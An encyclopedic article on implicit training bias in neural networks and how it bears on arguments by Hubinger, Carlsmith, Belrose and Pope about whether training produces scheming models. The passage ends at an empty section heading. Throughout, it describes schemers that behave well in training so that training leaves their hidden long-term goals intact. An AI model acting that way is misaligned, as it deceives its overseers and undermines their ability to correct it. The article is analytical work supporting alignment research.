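# Norm-free and path-dependent training bias, and alignment arguments that assume a fixed simplicity prior

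## Why the training data do not settle what a model learns

Training bias is the tendency of a training process to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Researchers also call it implicit bias, implicit regularization or inductive bias, and mostly study it to explain why neural networks do well on inputs outside their training data. In AI safety, it matters because it affects which motivations an AI system ends up with. A motivation here is a pattern in the model that favours actions predicted to bring about some result. Two arguments for expecting dangerous motivations, the counting argument and the simplicity argument, treat training as a draw from a fixed distribution over solutions, usually one that favours simple solutions. But mathematical results show that the bias of gradient descent, the standard training method, does not always amount to minimizing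 some measure of size. Some experiments also suggest path dependence, meaning that the finished model's behaviour is sensitive to the details and order of training. Whether these findings weaken the two arguments depends on exactly what the arguments assume about training.

### Many rules, one training set

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start at random values. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on the training data are from the correct ones. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, without using any inputs outside the training set. Most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of training examples.

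Large networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and a huge number of different parameter settings bring the training error to zero. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, count the possibilities in a small case. There are 128 strings of seven bits, and a rule labels each one 0 or 1. If the training set gives the labels for 64 of them, 2^64 rules (about 2 × 10^19) fit it, and any two of these rules differ on at least one of the other strings. A learner that chose among these rules with equal probability did no better than chance on the other 64 strings. Trained networks did far better when the true rule was simple, so something besides the data influences which rule they learn.

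Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) makes the same point with an image-sorting example. Every training image shows either a blue triangle, labelled "1", or a red square, labelled "2". A network could fit these data by sorting by colour or by shape, but the two rules give different labels for a red triangle, "2" by colour and "1" by shape. Hubinger says that gradient descent always finds the colour detector.

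The experiments mostly bear this out, though "always" is too strong. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built a training set in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested networks on images where the cues conflicted. Networks of three quite different designs relied on colour, scoring near 100 per cent when graded on it. Two scored 33 per cent on every other cue, which is chance with three labels, while the third learned a little of the others. The results varied little across ten random initialisations. On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age, but no single cue dominated so completely.

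Networks can also rely on cues other than colour, such as location. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a small network seemed to tell stars from moons but had learned where in the image each one appeared, and it fell to random guessing once location stopped being informative. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains that tests of this kind measure which cue determines the network's answer when cues disagree, and that the network may still represent the other cue. Which cue the network follows can also change with the training data and the design of the test.

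### Norms

Theorists understand training bias best in linear regression. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and correct answer 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit the example, including (1, 2), (5, 0) and (0, 2.5), but these three predict 1, 5 and 0 on a new input, (1, 0). If training starts from weights of zero, every gradient step is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the weights stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2) and converge to (1, 2). This is the fitting solution closest to the starting point, at a distance of about 2.24, compared with 5 and 2.5 for the other two.

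Length in this ordinary sense is the ℓ2 norm. A norm assigns every vector or matrix a size, which is zero only for the zero vector, doubles when the vector doubles, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes. (With a quasi-norm, the size of a sum may exceed the sum of the sizes by up to some fixed factor.) The choice of norm affects which solution counts as smallest. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the weights, and its smallest fitting solution is (0, 2.5), which gradient descent does not reach. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) describes a widespread hope that the result for linear regression would carry over to neural networks, with some other norm in place of ℓ2.

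### The fixed-prior model

Another way to describe training bias uses probability. A prior is a probability distribution over solutions before any data come in, and a posterior is the distribution after taking the data into account. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define a prior for neural networks by a thought experiment: set all the weights at random and see which function f the network computes. The share of draws that compute f is its prior probability, P(f). Now discard every draw that makes an error on the training set S. Among the draws that survive, the probability of f is

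P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Any account of training with this form is a fixed-prior model. The prior may differ from one architecture to another. "Fixed" means that the data do not alter it; they act only as a filter.

SGD does not work by discarding random draws, and Mingard and colleagues define the probability that SGD finds f as a separate quantity. It is an empirical hypothesis that the two probabilities are roughly equal. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) state it in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* as the assumption that SGD samples parameters close to uniformly within the region of zero error.

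The formula has a consequence that one can check. Take two functions f and g that both fit S, and divide one posterior by the other. P(S) cancels, which leaves

P(f | S) / P(g | S) = P(f) / P(g).

The right-hand side does not mention the data. Two solutions that both fit therefore keep the same relative odds whatever the data were, and this is the constant-odds property. With invented numbers for the colour and shape rules it looks like this:

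| Training images | Colour rule | Shape rule | All other rules that fit | Odds, colour to shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 3 to 1 |
| A few blue triangles and red squares | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3 to 1 |
| Many more of the same | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3 to 1 |
| The same, plus a red triangle with the label "1" | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 to 1 |

In the second row, the rules that still fit have a total prior probability of 0.20, so the probability of the colour rule rises to 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30 and that of the shape rule to 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10. Both rise by the same factor as other rules are eliminated, so their ratio stays at 3 to 1. Only an image that contradicts one of the two rules can change that ratio. To test the model, one could train many networks on each of two datasets that both rules fit, and count how often the networks learn each rule. If the prior is fixed,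 the ratio of the two counts must be the same for both datasets, apart from sampling error.

### Simplicity priors and what they measure

A fixed prior need not favour simplicity. A simplicity prior gives more probability to solutions with shorter descriptions. The standard theoretical example is Solomonoff's prior. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) states it as a weight proportional to 2^−K, where K is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight.

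*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) explains how a simplicity prior can come from counting. If every program of exactly L bits is equally probable and a task needs only K bits, the other L − K bits can be anything, so at least 2^(L−K) of the 2^L programs perform the task, a share of at least 2^−K. Whether equal probability over a network's parameters has a similar effect is an open problem, according to Bushnaq. Mingard and colleagues (2023) offer some evidence from small networks, where they found that a function's probability, P(f), falls roughly exponentially with a compression-based estimate of its complexity. However, the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and in their more strongly biased networks the two effects nearly cancelled. One simple rule can therefore be far more probable than one complex rule even if simple rules as a group are no more probable than complex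 ones.

Program length depends on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) compares an endless string of zeros with a string of ten zeros followed by endless ones. The first string has the shorter program in Python. In a language with different basic operations, the second does, and a learner using that language would predict a one after the tenth zero. Translating between two languages adds at most a constant number of bits, so theorists often set the problem aside. But a prior's weights depend exponentially on program length, so a shift of 20 bits can change a relative weight by a factor of about a million.

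Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that for a short sequence one can always choose a machine that predicts any given continuation. They reply that the dependence on the choice of machine disappears as the sequence grows. That is true when the extra data rule out the rival hypotheses. But it doesn't help decide between the colour rule and the shape rule if they agree on every training example. A million more blue triangles would not change the odds between the two rules, which would still depend on the choice of language.

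Circuit size, a different measure, is the number of elementary logic gates in the smallest circuit that computes a function. A three-line program can repeat an operation a million times, but a circuit without loops needs new gates for each repetition unless some shortcut exists, so a function can be simple by program length and complex by circuit size. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, often works instead with the number of parameters a network uses to encode an algorithm, since parameters are a resource that SGD actually has to deal with. Scimeca and colleagues estimated something close to this by looking for the smallest network that could memorise each cue. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even a network with 273,000 could not memorise orientation. This order largely matches the networks' preferences among the cues. Carlsmith also warns against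 calling a solution simple merely because it has a higher prior probability. If "simple" is used that way, "training favours simple solutions" is true by definition and predicts nothing.

### Minimising a norm, having a closed form, drawing from a prior

The claim that training prefers simple solutions can mean that training minimises a norm, that its bias has a closed form, or that it draws from a fixed prior, and people often confuse these. A bias has a closed form if it can be computed from the finished solution, without following the steps that led there. Minimising a norm meets that condition, but so does minimising the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its linearly independent rows. Rank is not a norm, because doubling a matrix would double any norm but leaves the rank unchanged. Razin and Cohen proved that norms fail to describe training on certain matrix problems, and they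 suggest rank as a better description.

A fixed prior does not need a norm either. If a laboratory trained networks by drawing random weights until a network fit the data, the fixed-prior formula would describe the results exactly, for any architecture, even though the procedure minimises nothing. P(f) depends only on f, so this bias too has a closed form in the broad sense, even if nobody can write a short formula for it.

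Minimising a norm does not guarantee a fixed prior either. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) recounts a known result about separating two classes with a straight line. Under common loss functions, gradient descent converges to the line with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training example. This is equivalent to minimising the ℓ2 norm among predictors that clear a set margin. For example, if the line must pass through the origin and the training set is a positive point at (2, 1) and a negative point at (−2, −1), the weights end up pointing along (2, 1). If the points are instead at (1, 2) and (−1, −2), the weights end up pointing along (1, 2). Both classifiers label both datasets correctly, so a fixed prior over classifiers could not make training always produce the first classifier on one dataset and the second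 on the other.

Some biases have no closed-form formula that is exact and the same for every dataset. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions*, define this strict requirement and construct families of very small networks that don't meet it. Vardi and Shamir had already proved that it fails for a single ReLU neuron, a unit that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. In one of their constructions, three different datasets have exactly the same set of weights that fit them, but training from zero reaches (5, −1, s) with s near −0.04, −0.11 or −0.21 depending on the dataset. A fixed prior also fails here, because the three datasets rule out exactly the same solutions. The failure is modest, because the trained neuron's ℓ2 norm is at most twice the smallest that would fit.

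A schemer is a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue its goals later. It can fit the training data as well as an honestly helpful model does. Under a fixed prior, the odds between the two would be the same for every training set that both fit. Without a fixed prior, the odds can change with the data even when both models fit the data perfectly. Predicting which motivation training selects therefore requires considering the particular data and, if path dependence is strong, their order.

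## The view that training picks the most numerous or simplest solution

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that gradient descent will by default produce schemers, which Hubinger calls deceptively aligned models. Hubinger reaches this conclusion twice, first assuming high path dependence and then low. If path dependence is low, similar training runs end in essentially the same solution, so one can predict the result by comparing finished models. Only this second argument relies on a fixed prior. In 2022 Hubinger thought both assumptions plausible and leaned slightly towards low path dependence. The prediction is about future systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned".

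The core idea appeared before the talk, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The paper calls a model pseudo-aligned if it does well in training while pursuing a goal other than the intended one. Pseudo-aligned goals outnumber aligned ones, so they are more likely to include some with short descriptions. The paper therefore predicts that, in most cases, several pseudo-aligned models will be simpler than any robustly aligned one.

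### Three reasons to behave well

Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. The talk describes an experiment in which an agent was trained on a video game where a gold coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the screen. The agent learned to go right instead of learning to get the coin. Developers can correct that mistake by moving the coin. Hubinger imagines that they have corrected every mistake of this kind, so that all the remaining candidates behave perfectly throughout training.

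Those candidates can still have different motivations. Hubinger uses an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, in which God looks for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and studies it to find out. Blaise Pascal has interests of his own but follows the Bible to stay out of hell. The matching models are:

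- an internally aligned model, whose own goal is an exact copy of the intended one;
- a corrigibly aligned model, whose goal is a pointer, meaning a rule for finding the intended goal within its knowledge of the world;
- a deceptively aligned model, which has some other long-term goal and behaves well so that training will leave that goal alone.

A reward-seeker, which chooses actions because it expects them to score well with whatever grades it, would also behave well. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris point out that the same reasoning justifies predicting reward-seeking and predicting nearly arbitrary long-term goals, since a model with either motivation would score highly in reinforcement learning (training by reward).

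Hubinger assumes that no training example distinguishes the three kinds of model. If the prior is fixed, the constant-odds property then implies that more adversarial examples cannot change the odds among them, which depend only on the prior.

### Comparing the simplest goals

Hubinger first counts the possible models of each type. There is essentially one internally aligned model, because only one goal is an exact copy of the intended goal. There are several corrigibly aligned models, because several pointers lead to that goal. There is a huge number of schemers, because a schemer can have any long-term goal.

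The talk then makes the comparison more precise by treating a model as three parts: a world model, a procedure for working out how to achieve goals, and a goal. Hubinger doubts that real models divide so neatly but expects the conclusions to carry over. Every candidate needs to understand the world and to plan, so Hubinger gives them all the same world model, of length W, and the same planning procedure, of length S. Only the length of the goal, G, differs. If each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, the shared parts cancel:

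P(schemer) / P(aligned) = 2^−(W + S + G_schemer) / 2^−(W + S + G_aligned) = 2^(G_aligned − G_schemer).

For an internally aligned model, G is the full length of the intended goal. G can be shorter for a corrigibly aligned model, but the model's pointer must lead to the intended goal in every situation that training covers. Hubinger compares such a model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. This rule is short and usually leads the duckling to its mother, but it fails if a human hatched the egg, and a rule without such failures takes longer to state. For a schemer, G is only the length of the shortest long-term goal, which might be to have as many gold coins as possible.

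The schemer's description length therefore stays the same as the intended goal becomes more complex, while the other two description lengths grow. Suppose the shortest long-term goal takes 30 bits (an invented figure). A 20-bit intended goal would be favored over it by a factor of 2^10, about a thousand, while a 100-bit intended goal would be disfavored by a factor of 2^70. Hubinger concludes that schemers must eventually win if developers keep asking for more complicated things.

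Hubinger argues that a schemer need not be more complex than an aligned model, even though it has to know the intended goal as well as have its own. The schemer doesn't need a second copy of the intended goal in its weights, because each time it runs it can work out what training rewards from its world model, which all the candidates have anyway. That takes extra computation but does not lengthen the description of the model.

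The conclusion depends on how complex the intended goal is. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) measures a goal's complexity given a good world model, since every candidate needs one. On this measure, scheming beats corrigible alignment only if a pointer to the intended goal takes many more bits than a very simple long-term goal. The paper suggests that for a language model whose only task is to predict text, the intended goal may be about as simple as any long-term goal, so scheming would have little or no advantage. Hubinger's talk treats "maximize human approval" as a harder case.

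*You Are What You Eat* (2025) extends the worry to training data that leave no ambiguity. Even if perfectly aligned behaviour is the unique best solution, a bias towards simplicity could lead training to a simpler and slightly worse one. This requires a model in which training gives up some accuracy for simplicity, unlike the formula P(f | S), which gives zero probability to any solution that makes an error.

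### Counting a whole class

Comparing only the simplest goal in each class is a shortcut that Hubinger says works well for simplicity priors. It does if there are few goals of each length. For example, if a class has one goal at every length from 30 bits upwards, the shortest has half of the class's total probability. But if the number of goals doubles with each extra bit, every length contributes the same amount, and the shortest goal is a small part of the total.

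Hubinger worked through a case where this matters in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). That essay, by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, objects that similar counting would wrongly predict that networks memorise their training data. In Hubinger's case, specifying the simplest aligned goal takes a bits. Specifying that a goal is long-term takes l bits, and specifying which long-term goal it is takes b more. Suppose a is 60, l is 40 and b is 30 (the numbers are invented). The simplest schemer's goal then takes 70 bits, ten more than the aligned goal, so comparing only the simplest goals favours the aligned model by about a thousand to one. But there are 2^30 ways to fill in the last 30 bits, and each gives a schemer with a weight of 2^−70. Their combined weight is 2^−40, against 2^−60 for the aligned models, which favours schemers by about a million to one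 (2^20).

So training can favor schemers as a group even if every one of them is more complex than the simplest aligned model. The calculation requires only that l is smaller than a, and that nearly every way of filling in the remaining bits gives a goal that would motivate scheming. Hubinger accepts that one could dispute the first condition, but would go further and guess that even the simplest schemer's goal is shorter than the aligned one.

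A program's prior probability halves with each additional bit because the prior treats every bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1, much as in Bushnaq's derivation of a simplicity prior. Hubinger claims only that this prior is a reasonable first approximation for neural networks.

### Speed, and how far "underwater" training starts

Besides simplicity, Hubinger considers one other bias, toward speed, which favors models that need less computation to produce an answer. This bias works against schemers. An aligned model can start directly on the task, while a schemer first has to reason that its long-term goal is to get gold coins, that it will get more of them if training doesn't change it, and that it should therefore do the task well for now.

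A training process that strongly favoured fast models might therefore avoid schemers, but Hubinger expects it would also produce worse models. In the translation models the talk uses as evidence, error on new text was highest at around the smallest size that could fit the training data almost perfectly, and larger models did better. Hubinger infers that real-world patterns tend to be simple to describe but not necessarily quick to compute, so developers who want capable models will move away from favouring speed. This inference is shaky because a smaller network has both less computation and fewer parameters. If simplicity is measured in parameters, as Carlsmith prefers, changing the network's size does not cleanly separate a bias towards speed from a bias towards simplicity.

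A penalty on average computation might do better than a limit on the maximum. Hubinger suggests that models which write out their reasoning before answering may already face such a penalty, if training rewards short reasoning. The penalty would discourage the extra steps on easy inputs, but scheming might still be the easiest route on hard inputs that need long reasoning anyway. *Risks from Learned Optimization* also warns that if the intended goal is slow to work out, penalising computation time can favour a model that pursues a quicker substitute.

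Hubinger expresses the overall disadvantage of aligned models in "bits underwater", the amount of additional selection developers would have to apply to make an aligned model the likely result. At 10 bits, schemers are about a thousand times as likely as aligned models, and Hubinger thinks an ordinary step such as training several models and combining them might be enough. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training from scratch. Hubinger guesses that aligned models start at a disadvantage, but doesn't estimate its size in the talk.

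### Counting without a simplicity prior

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimates a roughly 25 per cent probability that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, given a model that is goal-directed, knows that it is in training and is somewhat more capable than a human. Part of that estimate comes from arguments about the path that training takes, and much of the rest comes from a counting argument that doesn't involve simplicity.

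Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. To score highly, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal: gold coins during the episode, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, because any of these goals would give it a reason to collect coins for now. There are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

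Carlsmith doubts the last step, which assumes that training is equally likely to pick each high-scoring model. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with 100 Chinese restaurants and 10 Mexican ones. If he was equally likely to pick each restaurant, there is a 91 per cent chance he ate Chinese food. But if he chose a cuisine first and we don't know his tastes, 50 per cent may be a better guess. Training might likewise favour schemers or non-schemers as a class, in which case the number of models in each class matters much less.

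Training can also overcome a very large difference in counts in relatively few steps. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 additional steps would make up the difference, and a large training run may have more than a million. This argument works only if training selects against schemers, for example because the extra reasoning that scheming requires slightly lowers reward. If schemers and non-schemers score exactly the same and training draws from a fixed prior, the odds stay at 2^100 to 1 however many steps are added.

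Carlsmith finds the hazy counting argument more persuasive. A model could become a schemer in many ways and still score highly, so without a good account of why training would avoid schemers, the possibility that it produces one deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters. For example, a model could seek high reward because it wants the staff who built it to get a pay rise, but Carlsmith gives that possibility little weight because so few goals work that way. But the argument does not derive a probability from the count, and Carlsmith calls it "unprincipled and informal".

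### Storing a concept and pointing at it

Carlsmith's simplicity argument also starts from the premise that many different goals would motivate scheming. Training can therefore select the simplest of them, while the goals of non-schemers have to meet tighter constraints. How much simpler a schemer could be than a non-schemer depends on what a network has to store.

Carlsmith estimates that if a network had to store a separate copy of the concept of honesty to pursue it, the copy would take up at most about a million parameters. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses no more than 1 per cent of them on at least 10,000 concepts of similar complexity. A million parameters is a millionth of the model. But the schemer would not save even that much, because it also has to understand honesty to behave well in training. The two models therefore differ only in which concept guides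 their behaviour.

A goal's simplicity therefore depends on how many extra parameters a model needs to point at a concept already in its world model. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but it is not obvious that a model which understands both would need more parameters to pursue it. It would need more if the world model worked like a numbered database. If pleasure is entry 15 and wabi-sabi is entry 125,355, naming the first takes about 4 bits and naming the second takes about 17. A schemer could then use whichever suitable goal had the lowest number. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best form of the simplicity argument but doubts that anyone should rely on the database picture.

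Another reason for doubt is that scheming may need extra machinery, such as circuits for deciding when to stop behaving well, which could take up parameters. The argument also implies that if training selects strongly for simplicity and its path doesn't matter, models would tend to end up with the simplest long-term goal whatever they were trained on. If that goal happened to be maximising hydrogen, training would tend to produce hydrogen maximisers even if every task was about gold coins. Carlsmith finds this implausible. One could reply that training makes frequently used concepts easier for a model's goals to refer to, but that would also help the intended goal and reward, which come up in training all the time.

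### Fifty parameters or a million billion to one

Carlsmith then estimates the largest saving that pointing could give. Suppose the world model contains 2^50 (about 10^15) concepts that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each one a different label, so an efficient labelling needs at most 50 bits on average. If the simplest goal of a high-scoring non-schemer has a label of average length, a schemer can save at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters in a model with a trillion, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

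Carlsmith compares the parameters saved by a simpler goal with the extra computation that scheming requires. If a network can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence and a schemer uses ten of them to decide to behave well, that is 0.1 per cent of its computation. Even the generous estimate of a million parameters is only 0.0001 per cent of the network. Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, though the calculation is rough. A model might do this reasoning in parallel with its other work, or remember the conclusion instead of deriving it every time.

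Under a prior proportional to 2^−K, where K is description length in bits, the same saving of 50 bits looks completely different:

2^−(K − 50) / 2^−K = 2^50 ≈ 10^15.

The prior makes the simpler goal about a million billion times as likely as the other. Both calculations are correct, but they give different results because they treat simplicity differently. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could matter. A simpler goal could increase reward by leaving parameters free for other work, though fifty spare parameters in a trillion would add almost nothing. Or training could favour simple solutions in addition to favouring reward, in which case the size of the advantage depends on how strongly it favours them. Carlsmith finds the contribution to reward the more convincing reason to expect simplicity to matter, and does not assume that training selects models in proportion to 2^−K.

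The strength of the simplicity argument thus depends on the rate at which training converts bits into odds. The table shows the odds in favour of the simpler goal for several possible rates:

| Each bit multiplies the odds by | 10 bits simpler | 50 bits simpler | 10,000 bits simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 to 1 | 10^15 to 1 | 10^3010 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 to 1 | 117 to 1 | 10^414 to 1 |
| 1.01 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 10^43 to 1 |
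| 1 | even | even | even |

With a gap of 50 bits, the argument could be overwhelming or negligible depending on the rate, but with a gap of 10,000 bits, even a weak preference for simplicity would be enough. Hubinger's "bits underwater" measure odds, and they equal the difference in description length only in the first row.

One reason to use a factor of 2 is that Bushnaq's derivation would give it if the reasoning carried over from programs to network weights. For that to happen, the weights that a simpler goal leaves unused would have to be free to take any value, and gradient descent would have to reach each kind of solution roughly in proportion to the number of weight settings that produce it.

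Weighing speed against simplicity also requires a conversion rate. If each additional step of reasoning halved a model's probability, ten steps would cancel only ten bits of the schemer's 50-bit advantage, and schemers would still be favored by a factor of 2^40. But measured as shares of the network's resources, the same ten steps use 20 million times as much as the schemer saves by needing 50 fewer parameters.

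### What each version assumes about training

All these arguments compare finished models and leave out the path by which training reaches them. They differ in what they assume about training bias:

| Argument | Assumption about training bias | Does it need a fixed prior? |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, simplest goal in each class | Probability falls steeply with description length, the simplest goal stands in for its class, and any bias towards speed is too weak to reverse the result | Yes |
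| Hubinger, whole class | Probability halves with each bit, and the many ways of completing a long-term goal add up | Yes |
| Carlsmith, strict counting | Training is equally likely to reach any individual high-scoring model, under some way of counting models | Yes, a uniform one |
| Carlsmith, hazy counting | Nobody has strong reason to think that training favours non-schemers | No |
| Carlsmith, simplicity as a contribution to reward | Training favours whatever scores best, and a simpler goal frees enough parameters to raise the score | No |
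| Carlsmith, simplicity as a separate preference | Among models that score equally well, training favours goals that are easier to point at, strongly enough for a small saving to matter | Only if the strength of the preference is the same for every dataset |

The hazy argument assumes the least, but it is also the easiest to override with evidence. In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith describes it as a way to reason when one knows little about which goals training favours, and he accepts that good evidence of a bias against schemers could quickly outweigh it.

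## The view that counting says nothing about what training selects

AI researchers Nora Belrose, of EleutherAI, and Quintin Pope reject even the hazy argument. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they argue that the number of ways to be a schemer is no evidence of whether training will produce one. Their objection would apply even if gradient descent always minimised a norm. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Carlsmith's 25 per cent is not quite comparable, since it is conditional on the model being goal-directed and aware that it is in training.

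### The same argument applied to memorising

Belrose and Pope build a parallel argument about overfitting, in which a network fits the training data but does badly on new inputs. An overfitting network can give almost any answers to questions it has not seen, while one that generalises must give the right answers. There are therefore more overfitting networks, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. Since it usually doesn't, they conclude that arguments of this form are unreliable.

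Belrose and Pope's worked example is four-digit addition, a task from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2022), which averaged results over more than 1,000 training runs for each size of training set. There are 100,000,000 pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways of assigning an answer to every pair. Of these functions, 19,999^99,999,008 fit a training set of 992 problems. One drawn at random from those would get only about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million or so problems right, and roughly one in 10^185,000,000 would get more than half of them right. Belrose and Pope point out that the trained networks generalise anyway.

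*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, showed that real networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. They added a term to the loss function that rewarded wrong answers on data outside the training set, then searched near the points that ordinary training had passed through. They found badly generalising networks close to every one. In one experiment, these networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but scored below 53 per cent on a two-class test, where guessing gives 50. Networks trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5 per cent.

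These results refute the idea that training picks uniformly among the functions that fit. They are weaker evidence against the claim about schemers, because a schemer need not overfit. It can answer correctly on new inputs that resemble its training data and misbehave only when it sees a good opportunity, so ordinary test accuracy cannot distinguish it from an honest model.

Carlsmith accepts that before anyone had run the experiments, people reasoning hazily would have given overfitting substantial weight, and he thinks this would have been reasonable. He returns to the example of Bob, who is choosing a restaurant. If Bob turns out to play golf in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn little about where he eats. Similarly, SGD's success counts against scheming only if it comes from a preference for some kind of model that includes honest models and excludes schemers. The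 obvious candidate is a preference for simple models, but then we still have to ask whether schemers are simpler.

### Functions, programs and parameter settings

Hubinger's main answer, in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, is that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or parameter settings that produce each function, not the functions themselves. Suppose the data are points on a straight line. Only one function continues the line, but a huge number of programs compute it, because adding comments to the shortest one keeps producing more. Another commenter imagines the network as a Python file of fixed size. A table of memorised answers fills half the file, whereas a short general rule would leave nearly all of it free to hold anything.

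A smaller case can show the difference exactly. The inputs are the numbers 1 to 6, each with a label of 0 or 1, and the training data label 1, 2 and 3 as 0. The true rule labels everything 0. The programs are all the seven-bit strings in an invented language. If the first bit is 0, the program gives every input the label in the second bit and ignores the other five. If the first bit is 1, the other six bits are a table with one label for each input. The true rule has 32 programs of the first kind, because the five ignored bits can be anything. Eight tables also fit the training data, and one of them is all zeros.

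| What one counts | Number that fit the data | Number that follow the true rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Programs in this language | 40 | 33 | 82.5% |
| Programs in a less convenient language | 9 | 2 | 22% |

In the less convenient language, a program that starts with 0 works only if the next five bits are also 0, and the seventh bit gives the label. The data and the true rule are the same in every row. Someone who counts functions should expect memorising. So should someone who counts programs in the less convenient language, but someone who counts them in the first language should expect the true rule.

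For real networks, the nearest equivalent is to measure how much of parameter space produces each behaviour. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that randomly initialised weights would land in the region around a trained network where its behaviour barely changes. For a language model with 31 million parameters, the chance is about one in 10^360,000,000. Overfitting networks occupy smaller regions than networks that generalise, so counting parameter settings corrects the wrong answer that counting functions gives about overfitting. Scherlis and Belrose also think that training favours larger regions, but doubt that it samples them exactly in proportion to size.

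Belrose therefore accepts something close to Hubinger's correction. Part of their remaining disagreement is about what the term "counting argument" covers. Engineers choose the distribution from which they draw a network's initial weights, so using that distribution does not assume indifference, and Belrose would not call an argument based on it a counting argument.

But a larger region does not always hold a better solution. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured regions by moving a trained network's weights in 500 random directions until its training loss passed a threshold. Adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set generally led to networks with smaller regions, as expected. But they also took networks trained on many images of handwritten digits and measured their regions using the loss on a small part of that data. These networks fitted the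 small dataset and generalised far better than networks trained on it alone, yet their regions were much smaller. On two other tasks, they found cases where the order was reversed. Fan and colleagues infer that good solutions exist even when data are scarce, but take up too little space for training to find them. An intended motivation could likewise fit all the training data but occupy less space than an unintended one.

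Nobody has made such a measurement for schemers. When Hubinger turned to parameter settings, defenders of the essay replied that "more parameter settings encode schemers" is an empirical claim that could easily be false. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had earlier published similar counting theorems, which he now considers irrelevant. He likewise argues that rescuing the argument would require estimating the volume of parameter space that leads to scheming. He thinks anyone who could do this could probably make fundamental contributions to the theory of why networks generalise.

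Turner also objects to the claim in Hubinger's talk that there is essentially one internally aligned model. This is wrong as a count of parameter settings because swapping two hidden units, for example, changes the parameters without changing what the network computes. Hubinger replied that the talk was high-level, and agreed that we do not understand parameter space well enough to count in it effectively. Description length is a stand-in that is easier to reason about.

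The critics are right that this leaves the central claim unsupported. In the earlier example with invented numbers, if specifying a long-term goal took 70 bits instead of 40, the odds would change from a million to one in favor of schemers to a thousand to one in favor of aligned models. Nobody has measured either description length in a real network.

### Indifference and simplicity

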